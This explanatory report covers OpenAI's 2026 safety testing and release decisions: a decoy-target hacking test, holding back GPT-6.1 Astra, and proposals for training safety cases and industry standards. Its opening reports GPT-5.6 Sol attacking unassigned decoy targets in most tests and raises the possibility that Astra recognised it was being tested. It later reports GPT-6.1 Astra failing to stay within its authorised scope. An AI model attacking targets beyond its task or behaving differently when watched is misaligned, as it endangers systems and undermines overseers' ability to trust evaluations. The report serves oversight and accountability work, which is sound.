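OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation involved in the July incident, and added decoy targets that a model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, the next model, never did. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of tests, and even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of about 3%. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI now advises developers to check for this.

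OpenAI had used the same approach before, with a model trained for long tasks. It paused internal access to the model after employees saw failures that existing tests had missed. It then built tests from those failures and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

### GPT-6.1 Astra and the decision to release

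On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date in *Path to Astra* and reported that it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Later that month, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that version had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

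OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 in October if it had assumed that the good results for GPT-6 Astra also applied to its successor. The decision to hold it back is therefore one of the clearest cases of a company changing its plans because it repeated tests on a new version. Holding back a release protects customers, but a model can cause harm before release, as the July incident showed, so OpenAI also needs to make similar decisions during training.

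On 28 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for these decisions in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It wants this documentation to develop into a safety case, which is a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it can't yet make its own as rigorous.

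Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. The people in charge of training would be accountable for safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would also track where they had used a model's output, so they could find any training data the model had written or graded if it proved unsafe. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

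The reviewers with a veto would all work for the company that wants to continue the run. At OpenAI, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may also oversee safety decisions. Outsiders have mostly checked such decisions after they were made. METR's review of the July incident appeared in August, after OpenAI had resumed much of its training. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that Anthropic restarted outside hacking tests while its METR review was still only planned. The embedded evaluators who arrived at both companies in the autumn could examine such decisions earlier.

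OpenAI also says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Around the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the proposal leaves open how to enforce the standards and what role governments might have. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident.
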